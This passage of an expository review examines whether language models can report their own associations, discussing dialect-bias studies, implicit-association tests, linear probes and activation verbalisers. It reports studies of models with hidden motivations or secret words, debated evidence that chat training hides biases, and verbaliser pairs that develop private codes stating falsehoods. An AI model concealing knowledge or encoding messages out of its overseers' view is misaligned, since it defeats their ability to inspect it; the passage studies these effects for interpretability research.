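Lindsey reads the dispute between Binder and Song similarly. In the 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to their access to the concepts they have learned. He does not think it shows that they are aware of how they process information. Researchers have also trained models to describe their own internal features, and Singh and colleagues attribute models' advantage at this task to the same kind of familiarity with their own concepts.

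Privileged access matters most for questions about the model itself, such as whether it relied on a hint or what it would do in an untested situation. The merger in Christiano's example is a fact about the world, so a second system with the same information could give the trading system's owner the true answer they need just as well.

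## Answers that deny associations found by indirect tests

Developers train chat models not to insult social groups, but they have no reason to train them to call an ordinary word like "cause" neutral. If a model's predictions link a group with laziness, this training may make its answers differ from its associations. Several studies have found such a difference, but most compare a model's associations with the statements it agrees with, so they don't show whether the model would report those associations if asked about them.

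### One message in two dialects

A dialect can have connotations, just as a word can. Sociolinguists study them with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and judge the speakers' characters. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it for language models. They compared standard American English with African American English (AAE), a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. Their method, matched-guise probing, works as follows:

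1. Take a tweet in AAE, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and a version with the same meaning in standard English ("I am so happy …").
2. Put each version into the same unfinished sentence: A person who says "…" tends to be
3. Record the probability of a trait word, such as "lazy", as the next word in each case.
4. Divide the probability after the AAE version by the probability after the standard version, and take the logarithm.
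5. Average the results over many pairs of tweets, and repeat with other unfinished sentences.

In symbols, the score for a trait x over n pairs is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ ln [ P(x | AAE textᵢ) / P(x | standard textᵢ) ].

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.004 after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.002 after the standard version, that pair would contribute 0.69 to the average. A positive average means the model associates the trait more with AAE. The dialect takes the place of the test word in this prediction score, so the frequency of "lazy" cancels out.

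Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 matched pairs. Because people who write in different dialects often write about different things, they also tested 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results. For comparison, they replaced the tweets with direct mentions of Black and White people and measured the same adjectives. The table lists the five adjectives that three of the models associated most strongly with AAE and with Black people.

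| Model | Speakers of AAE | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not GPT-3, with human feedback. On a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable), the adjectives for Black people averaged −0.22 in GPT-3 and 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The adjectives for speakers of African American English (AAE) hardly changed, averaging −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5. In both models, the adjectives for AAE speakers were less favourable than those Americans chose for African Americans in any of four studies between 1933 and 2012, although the participants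 in those studies were describing a racial group, not the writers of particular tweets.

The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 22.8% of those who wrote in standard English.

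Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal their racism, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Both columns of the table come mainly from next-word probabilities, so neither shows how a model answers a question about its associations. The columns also concern different things, a way of writing and the name of a group, so training may have changed what the models predict after "Black" without affecting what they predict after a tweet in AAE. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this could happen because developers know about open racism and remove it but take no such steps against prejudice about dialects. To show concealment, an experimenter would have to ask a model about its associations with AAE and find that it denies them.

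### Word association in models that pass bias tests

Many models do not let users see their next-word probabilities. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only the model's replies. It imitates the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The prompt gives a model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and tells it to write one label after each word. The score is

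bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit it) − 1.

If Julia gets only words like "wedding" and Ben gets only words like "office", the score is 1. An even split gives 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype gives −1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models on 21 stereotypes. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, did very well on existing bias tests. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people had done something bad, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time. But on the word association test, it scored 0.998 when labelling pleasant and unpleasant words "black" or "white". In a typical reply, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black". It scored 0.762 for associating men with careers and women with family, and 0.683 for associating boys with science and girls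 with the humanities.

The score for race depends heavily on the labels. When Bai and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with typical names, GPT-4 scored −0.003 in the same round of tests, and the average over all eight models was −0.027. They found some bias against African names when they pooled results across prompts, but it was weaker. The words "black" and "white" also name colours, and "black" has unpleasant associations, as in "a black mood", that may have nothing to do with people.

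*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined this ambiguity in the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B. In the indirect test, the model matched "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". In the direct test, it rated its agreement with the statement that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet".

| Test | Base model | Chat model | Unbiased result |
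|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | about 0% |
| Indirect: makes the stereotyped match | 64.1% | 91.4% | about 50% |

So chat training made the model much less likely to agree with the stereotype but more likely to produce it. When told in the prompt that the words were colours, the chat model made the stereotyped match 93.6% of the time, about as often as without the hint. With names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", it did so 38.5% of the time, a slight bias in the opposite direction.

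Activations in the smaller Llama 3 8B supported the same interpretation. In the indirect test, the chat version's activations for "black" and "white" resembled those from prompts about colour, while the base version's activations fitted race and colour about equally well. Sun and colleagues suggest that the chat model doesn't recognise the test as being about race, so its training against racism has no effect. When they replaced the activations with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the direct and indirect tests may have measured different senses of the same word. If so, a model that called the colour black unpleasant and rejected an insult to Black people would not be denying the association found by the indirect test.

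Associations like these can still affect how models treat people. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent profiles of two people and then choose, for example, which of them should apply for a secretarial job and which for an executive one. The odds of a biased choice were about 2.7 times as high for each additional point on the association score. However, GPT-4 completed the association test and the decision task in response to a single prompt, so its word associations may have influenced its decision. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used a similar test with medical cases and classified 66.4% of the valid decisions as discriminatory.

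### When naming the dialect increases the bias

Hofmann and colleagues found more favourable associations when they named a group than when they showed the models text in its dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) report that naming the dialect can instead make associations less favourable. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked three chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model) for ratings. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on six pairs of opposite traits, such as politeness and rudeness. They rated some tweets alone and others next to their counterparts. In half the conditions, the prompt also said which dialect each tweet was in.

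Even without labels, the models rated the AAE tweets less favourably. When they rated tweets one at a time, the gap in articulation ratings was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. Rating the tweets side by side increased most of the gaps, by an average of about 52% in DeepSeek-V3.

Labels increased the gaps further in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model, but only in side-by-side ratings. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama rated tweets one at a time, they showed less bias with the label than without it. Kondapally and colleagues write in their discussion that labels increased bias in every model and on every trait, a stronger claim than their results support.

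Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, had already found that models showed more bias when told that a writer used a dialect than when shown text in that dialect. Ten models compared a writer of standard German with a writer of one of seven regional dialects, such as Bavarian. The models saw either pairs of texts (350 in all) or only descriptions such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". They then assigned adjectives to the writers, as in Bai's test, or recommended jobs, homes and courses for them.

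The three studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Hofmann and colleagues | Kondapally and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Race | Dialect | Dialect |
| Text shown with the label | No | Yes | No |
| What the model judges | A person | A tweet | A writer |
| Presentation | One at a time | Both ways | Side by side |
| Measurement | Next-word probabilities | Ratings | Choices |

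The kind of label is one plausible reason. Developers train models to be careful about race, but probably do much less about Alemannic. The label "AAVE", another name for AAE, falls between the two. It may make a model more careful when it rates one tweet, but emphasise the contrast when it sees two. Bai and colleagues also found that models show more bias when they make comparisons. When asked whether a female student should study science, GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time, but when it had to divide science and the humanities between a man and a woman, it tended to give science to the man.

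Another reason is that a rating of a tweet isn't necessarily a rating of its writer. When tweets were rated one at a time without labels, Kondapally and colleagues found the largest gaps for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, and the smallest for determination. A model could give a low score for sophistication because of informal spellings such as "nite nite", which appears in one of the AAE tweets. This would still be unfair if the score affected someone's job application, but it is different from predicting that the writer is lazy. The prompt for labelled pairs also puts the standard tweet first, so a preference based on position could have contributed to the results for those pairs.

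To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the same models with both kinds of label, with and without the texts, and both alone and side by side.

### Reasoning before answering

Apsel and Jones tested how reasoning step by step before replying affects models' scores on Bai's word association test. They used the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. The table gives the average scores.

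| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The reductions for GPT and Claude were statistically significant, while the changes for Gemini and Llama were not. The result for Claude is easier to interpret because the same model was tested with reasoning on and off, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Across all the models, reasoning reduced bias most on the test that associated race with guilt. It made almost no difference on the skin tone test, where words like "dark" and "light" have many uses unrelated to people.

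Apsel and Jones then ran the test on Hauser and Schwarz's eight verbs. Without reasoning, the models tended to match "cause" and the rest of the negative group with unpleasant words, although they had not rated the two groups of verbs significantly differently. Reasoning did not significantly change the matches. This test had 200 replies in each condition, compared with 3,000 in the test on stereotypes, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the scores for GPT and Claude rose slightly, so there is no sign of the large drop seen with stereotypes.

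Apsel and Jones suggest that the models apply values they learned in training when they reason, and that those values cover social groups but not verbs. If so, a model with a low score after reasoning may still have the association. It may have recognised the stereotype and chosen other labels.

Direct ratings and indirect associations also differ for the verbs, where developers have no reason to discourage an answer. So a similar gap for a social group is not enough to show that chat training caused it.

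### Asking models to judge their own associations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tried to have models reflect on the associations they had just shown. A model first filled the two blanks in a sentence such as "… relates to career as … relates to family" from a mixed list of words for two groups, such as five men's names and five women's names. It then rated its agreement with a version that the researchers had filled in to match the stereotype. GPT-4o completed the sentence about science and the arts stereotypically in 79% of trials but agreed with the stereotype in 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the sentence about careers and family stereotypically in 89% of trials and agreed with the stereotype in 21%.

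Those gaps look larger than they are, because the two tests have different baselines. A model with no stereotypes would never agree with the sentence, but it would sometimes complete it with the stereotype by chance. This would happen 28% of the time if it picked two of the ten words at random (5/10 × 5/9), and 50% of the time if it always picked one word from each group. The six models' scores for occupations, between 73% and 100%, are a clear sign of a stereotype, but their scores for race, between 27% and 46%, are not.

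In the second step, which Zhao and colleagues call self-reflection, they asked the model whether it agreed with the result, not whether it would have filled the blanks that way. The question is also ambiguous, since one of their templates says that one group "is associated with" an attribute. Agreement might reflect the fact that men hold most of the jobs in question, and disagreement might reflect a judgment that the association is unfair.

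They also trained two small Llama 3.2 base models to prefer harmless answers, repeating both tests every 100 steps. Agreement with the stereotypes fell almost to zero, while the rate of stereotyped completions stayed roughly steady. This fits other comparisons of models with and without such training. Training reduced open agreement with stereotypes in Llama 3 70B and made GPT-3.5's associations with Black people more favourable than GPT-3's, but indirect measures of stereotyping stayed roughly the same in GPT-3.5 and rose in Llama 3 70B.

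Most of these indirect measures are answers to questions. Only matched-guise probing mainly measures next-word probabilities, and Hofmann and colleagues had to modify it for GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't reveal all the probabilities they needed. The tests by Bai, Sun, Zhao, Apsel and Bui all give the model a task and score its reply. Kondapally and colleagues measure some probabilities, but these are probabilities of ratings. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) describe a general shift from measuring models' internal representations to using prompts like these. A gap between the results of a prompted association test and a direct question is therefore a gap between two kinds of answer, and is little evidence of whether either matches the model's predictions.

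### Reporting an association and endorsing it

Three questions about a dialect are easy to confuse: what it suggests to many people, what the model associates with it, and whether the model endorses that association. Here is the matched-guise item about laziness, rewritten to ask each question about a tweet in AAE.

| What the question asks about | Wording | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
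| Many people's associations | Do many Americans assume that a person who writes like this is lazy? | Studies of how people judge the dialect |
| The model's associations | Are you more likely to predict the word "lazy" after this message than after the same message in standard English? | The model's own matched-guise score |
| Endorsement | Does writing like this make it more likely that a person is lazy? | Evidence about the people who write this way |

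A model could reject a prejudice and still report that the prejudice exists and that its own word predictions reflect it. It would fail to report accurately if it said that the prejudice doesn't exist or denied an association that its probabilities clearly show.

The first two answers can also differ. Surveys show that Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, but the models Bui and colleagues tested mostly gave them adjectives such as "unfriendly". An accurate account of what Germans think would therefore have misdescribed those models' associations. Removing an association from a model could also make it worse at answering the first question. Bai and colleagues note that a model with no implicit bias at all might be unable to recognise stereotypes.

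Most of these studies asked a model to agree with a stereotype, judge a person or rate a text. None asked about the model's own associations as directly as the second question does. The studies give good evidence that a model can reject a stereotype in one answer and reproduce it in another, but very little evidence about whether it would report the association if asked.

Refusals need a separate category. Llama 3.1 8B refused to rate 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the standard ones when given them one at a time, often on the grounds that it shouldn't judge people. Refusing is a reasonable response to a question about someone's character, but it doesn't show what the model associates with the tweets. Kondapally and colleagues excluded refusals from their analysis, so their results for Llama describe only the tweets it rated.

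Chat training could still make a model's reports less accurate. People who rate its answers may mark down any sentence that links AAE with laziness, even one that correctly describes a common prejudice. An experimenter could test for this by asking the first two questions about both AAE and words with no social meaning, such as "peddle", and matching the items by the strength of their prediction scores. If a chat model described its associations with "peddle" correctly but denied equally strong ones with AAE, the subject's sensitivity would be a likely cause. Repeating the test at several stages of chat training would show whether the denials appeared during that training.

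## Looking inside the model for knowledge its answers omit

If a model's answer describes the results of "cause" as neutral, the model may never have formed a general association between the verb and bad results, or it may have one that its answer omits. Prediction scores can't fully distinguish these cases, because separate links between "cause" and words like "damage" could also produce a high score. A more direct test is to record the model's activations while it answers and check whether they contain the right answer.

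The usual tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(property | h) = σ(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. If the probe gives the right answer where the model's reply is wrong, the model may have had knowledge it didn't state.

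### Facts that a model can rank but rarely state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that applies equally to a model's words and to its activations. Knowing a fact, on their definition, means ranking correct answers to a question above incorrect ones. Suppose a question has a set A of correct answers and a set B of plausible but incorrect ones, and a method S gives each answer a score. Then

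K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(incorrect)) / (|A| × |B|).

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0.5 if the scores are random. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 otherwise.

An external scoring method uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. An internal method may also use activations. For theirs, they applied a linear probe to the model's activations after it had processed the question and a candidate answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average K than every external one.

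One of their questions is which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table gives some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
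| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model would answer "BMW" about three times in four, but the probe ranks both correct answers first. The probe gives "Volvo" a probability of only 0.080, so a perfect K doesn't mean it would classify each correct answer as correct on its own.

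The full study tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. The probe gave a higher K than any external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama 3 8B to 57% higher for Gemma.

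In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave that answer a probability below 0.01. The probe had not learned to favour unusual answers, because its correct training examples were the model's own first choices and its incorrect ones came from more random sampling. A shortcut based on probability would therefore have ranked these answers lower.

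The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal method to outperform every possible external one, but nobody can test them all. Asking the model to check an answer always revealed more knowledge than measuring its probability of generating that answer, which largely explains why the gap between internal and external methods was small in Llama. A better question might reveal more, so some of the knowledge counted as hidden may be detectable by external methods other than the three tested.

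### Where the gap is large, and where it closes

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) looked for a similar gap when the model only has to pick an option. They trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate. The activations therefore contained both the correct option and the model's choice, which sometimes differed.

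On four tests of science, medicine and social science, the first probe was at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 21.3 points more accurate than Qwen and 19.6 points more accurate than Llama. On questions about age stereotypes, it beat Qwen by 9.3 points and Llama by 29.3. The gap was largest on the subjects most like the dialect and race tests, where a model may tend to favor one answer over another.

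The probe may instead have outperformed Llama because it was trained on labelled examples, from which it could learn how often each option is correct. Llama had no such examples. In about half of the stereotype questions, the correct option is that the answer can't be determined from the text. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues also shifted the activations so that the model's choice would follow the first probe, and accuracy rose. That is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the model already had the knowledge, because the shift gives the model the probe's answer.

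Larger models may state more of what they know. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LUMOS* with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. This let them write four-option questions about things the text mentioned, including some whose names appeared in it exactly once. In the table, the answer score is the percentage of questions the model got right, and the probe score measures how well a linear probe separates correct from incorrect answers. The numbers in brackets are ranks among all conditions tested with that measure, where 1 is best.

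| Model size | Web facts: answers | Web facts: probe | Academic facts: answers | Academic facts: probe | Rare facts: answers | Rare facts: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 70.1 (23) | 83.3 (5) | 75.5 (17) | 80.2 (10) | 53.6 (23) | 84.3 (9) |
| 13 billion | 74.3 (19) | 82.5 (6) | 79.8 (7) | 76.2 (17) | 60.9 (20) | 82.2 (19) |
| 32 billion | 80.2 (5) | 78.3 (15) | 83.0 (1) | 71.3 (23) | 68.2 (13) | 84.3 (9) |

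Ye and colleagues compared ranks because the two kinds of score aren't on the same scale, since guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. In the smallest model, the probe ranks well above the answers on both web and academic facts. The answers rank higher on academic facts at 13 billion parameters, and on both kinds at 32 billion. This is partly because the probe's scores fell as the models grew. For rare facts, the probe still ranks higher at 32 billion, though by less than at 7 billion.

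A high probe score here is also weaker evidence than a high K. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe separating right from wrong answers may be detecting the model's uncertainty. A model can represent that its answer is probably wrong without representing the right answer.

If connotations follow the same pattern, large models should describe common ones well and omit mainly those that text rarely discusses, probably including semantic prosody. But all three studies are about facts and standard test questions, and none of them compares a probe with the model's predictions in ordinary text. Even the external scores in *Inside-Out* are answer scores in the sense used here, because the model is always responding to a question.

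A version of this experiment for connotation would need all three measurements. For "stingy", an experimenter could write several descriptions that have the same literal meaning but differ in attitude, such as "spends little, and the writer admires it" and "spends little, and the writer dislikes it". K would measure how well each method ranks the right description above the others. The experimenter would have to train the probe on different words and, as before, take the prediction score from ordinary sentences.

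The timing of the probe also matters. A probe that works while the model reads "The new supervisor caused" shows that the association is available during prediction. A second probe, at the end of a question about "cause" and just before the reply, tests whether the association is still available when the model answers. If only the first probe works, the model may have failed to retrieve the association when asked, rather than having it available and leaving it out.

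### When a probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from labels that the model never saw, so its accuracy may come partly from its own learning rather than from information in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes a standard check called a control task, in which the researcher gives the examples random labels and trains the same kind of probe on them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. If it reaches 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from its capacity to memorise. Simple probes are safer because a complex one can compute a property that the activations don't contain in any usable form.

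The objection is weak against *Inside-Out*, because training a linear probe on other books can't teach it who wrote a particular novel. It is stronger for stereotype questions, where one general rule covers many items. Connotations fall in between. A probe trained on "horrible" and "wonderful" could learn a general direction for pleasantness and apply it to "cause", even if the model never makes that connection when it answers.

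Holding out words prevents the probe from memorising them individually, but the probe may still learn to work out connotations from other information in the model. A second control is to train the probe on the initial word vectors, as Singh and colleagues did with their classifiers. If it does as well on those as on representations from later in the model, its success shows only that the model had information from which an answer could be worked out.

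The other limit is that a probe can find information in the activations without showing whether the model uses it. The removal test described for sentiment directions can help check this, and so can a swap. In a swap, the experimenter asks the model about "inflict", copies the part of the activations that the probe reads, and uses it to replace the same part when the model answers about "cause". If the reply changes from "neutral" to "bad", this kind of information can affect the answer. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also warn that a probe's failure doesn't prove the information is absent, because the activations may hold it in a form the probe can't read.

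### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so an experimenter has to know what to look for. Several other methods produce descriptions in ordinary language. The model that writes the description is called a verbaliser, and the model it describes is called the target.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about a target model's activations. Each oracle began as a copy of the target and was trained on about a million examples. Every prompt contained placeholder tokens, where the researchers added the target's activations, followed by a question. Some questions were about the target's instructions, such as the tone it had been told to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. For the rest, the oracle had to give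 the words just before or after the point where the activations were taken.

The researchers then tested the oracles on models with hidden knowledge. In one test, other researchers had trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles were the best method in three of four such tests. However, they often guessed wrong, and these guesses were hard to distinguish from correct ones because nobody had trained the oracles to express doubt.

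To test for a connotation, an experimenter could take the activations at "caused" in "The new supervisor caused" and ask the oracle whether the outcome will be good or bad, then do the same with "produced" in its place. A correct answer would be only modest evidence, because the oracle was trained on sentiment. Asking whom the writer blames in "The minister lectured the judge" would test it on a question less like those in its training.

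**Natural Language Autoencoders** need no questions or labels. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the method, in which one model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two models train together to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt activation ĥ. A description that omits something important should make the reconstruction worse.

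Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

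The published test closest to the connotation question uses this method. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) chose three properties of a text that help to predict its next words but that chat models probably get little training to report: a blogger's age group, when a book was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B about each property with 32 wordings, and gave the model either the text or only descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. With almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions.

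Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen, did far better from the text alone. So these properties were latent knowledge for the small model but would be a poor test of latent knowledge in the large one. This agrees with the trend Ye and colleagues found for common facts.

To apply the method to "thrifty" and "stingy", an experimenter would put each word in the same sentences and count how many descriptions mention approval or disapproval. Unlike a question, this procedure doesn't suggest an answer. But a missing connotation would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. A slight tone may contribute so little to the activation that training doesn't reward the verbaliser for mentioning it. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions became less informative about a book's period after early training, although the reconstructions kept improving.

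**Trained self-explanation** starts from descriptions that researchers already have. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as the names of cities. Automated tools had already labelled many features of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers inserted each of these features into a copy of the model and trained the copy to write the feature's label.

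On new features, the trained copy scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with the existing labels. An untrained copy scored 40, and reusing the label of the most similar training feature scored 59. With 0.8% of the training data, the trained copy reached 71% of its final score. Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features, scored 70, and the gap between it and the trained copy was larger on complete activations.

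This is some evidence of privileged access, but close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B described its features about as well as its own copy did. Li, Guo and colleagues found that performance rose with the similarity between the activations of the describing model and those of the model being described. The advantage may therefore come from having similar representations, as it did in the earlier comparisons of similar models.

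They also tested the trained copy on the difference between two activations. This method suits synonyms, because an experimenter could subtract the activation at "thrifty" from the activation at "stingy" in an otherwise identical sentence and ask the copy to describe the difference. On differences between factual sentences, the copy's descriptions predicted where a direction would be active with a correlation of only about 0.32, compared with 0.45 for features. If the training labels describe topics but omit tone, such as labeling a feature "words about money" when it responds only to stingy people, the copy will learn to leave tone out of its descriptions too.

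### Whose knowledge is the verbaliser describing?

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so if it can infer from the activations that the word was "stingy", it can add the disapproval from its own knowledge of the word. The description will then be right even if the target model doesn't represent disapproval.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility on two earlier methods. LatentQA, the starting point for Activation Oracles, trains a verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts activations into a model without such training. The paper began with questions from earlier evaluations of such methods, for instance about the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Patchscopes answered 38% correctly, and the LatentQA version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 64%. An ordinary copy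 of Llama that saw the text but no activations also answered 64% correctly, so a good score on these questions didn't require information from inside the target model.

They then trained another model to recover the original text from the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama answering from the recovered text got 82% of the currency questions right, compared with 79% for the verbaliser. It did somewhat worse than the verbaliser on the sports that athletes play, with 76% against 84%. The activations contained enough of the text for the verbaliser to succeed on most of these tasks just by recovering it.

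In the most informative experiments, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, listing each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. They then showed the model only questions about those people.

- When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA verbaliser got 72% of the countries right.
- When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it got 3% right. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped version better than the one the target had learned.
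- When both the names and the attributes were made up, neither method got a single answer right on any of the six attributes.
- When they taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser and not to the target, the verbaliser gave between 12% and 45% correct answers, depending on the attribute. Some of these would be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten values, but a faithful description of the target's knowledge would have contained none of the facts.

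Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test with Activation Oracles. The open models reached about 14%, up from about 5% without training, and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. They suggest that part of the failure comes from the target models, which could state the new facts over 80% of the time when asked open questions but were close to guessing on yes-or-no versions. Their secret-word test answers the criticism better, because the word never appeared in the prompt and the oracle had learned from the original model, so it could not have known which word a later version was hiding.

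Bazzani and Mossing's result also answers part of the objection. If the descriptions only repeated the text, Qwen should have done at least as well with the text itself. But the verbaliser had extra help, because the standard method begins by training it on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). This could teach a small model to mention things it would otherwise leave out, such as a writer's background. To test this, researchers could train another copy of Qwen to write the same summaries from the text, then check whether its summaries are as useful as the descriptions.

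Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true either. In an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right descriptions, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes. The verbaliser wrote false statements, and the reconstructor had learned which activations they stood for. An experimenter can look for this by changing "disapproving" to "approving" in a description. If the reconstruction doesn't get worse, the reconstructor wasn't getting the information about disapproval from that word.

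People who have tried Activation Oracles on reasoning models complain that the answers are often too vague to be wrong. Other answers confidently state made-up details, such as those of a different puzzle. The oracle's answers hardly changed when users gave the target model the same words in two situations, one where it had all the information it needed and one where some was missing. The oracle did better when users offered it several specific options. On politically sensitive topics, users couldn't tell whether an oracle had found the target's knowledge or was using its own, and an oracle that received no activations sometimes revealed more than one that did.

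Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across many descriptions and confirming them by other means. Its verbalisers also produce false details, and they write hundreds of tokens for each activation, so checking long texts takes a lot of computation. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones. They did this only briefly at the end of training, because doing it throughout made the descriptions vague.

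For connotations, the best control is to change the target and leave the verbaliser unchanged. Researchers could train the target on stories that always use "thrifty" with contempt, then check that its predictions have changed. If the verbaliser still reports approval, it is describing ordinary English usage or its own associations with the word. If it reports contempt, that must have come from the target, provided that the sentence doesn't reveal the tone.

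### Combining the three measurements

A verbaliser is most useful for suggesting what to look for, and a probe for testing the suggestion. The table combines a probe result with the prediction and answer scores for one connotation. A "yes" under prediction means that the word's score is well outside the range for equally neutral pairs. A "yes" under probe means that a simple probe trained on other words detects the connotation in the activations just before the reply, and does so better than its controls. A "yes" under answer means that the model states the connotation across several wordings of the question. The experimenter should first confirm that all three results are "yes" for obvious words like "stingy", because a "no" may only mean that a method is too weak.

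| Prediction | Probe | Answer | What it suggests | What to check next |
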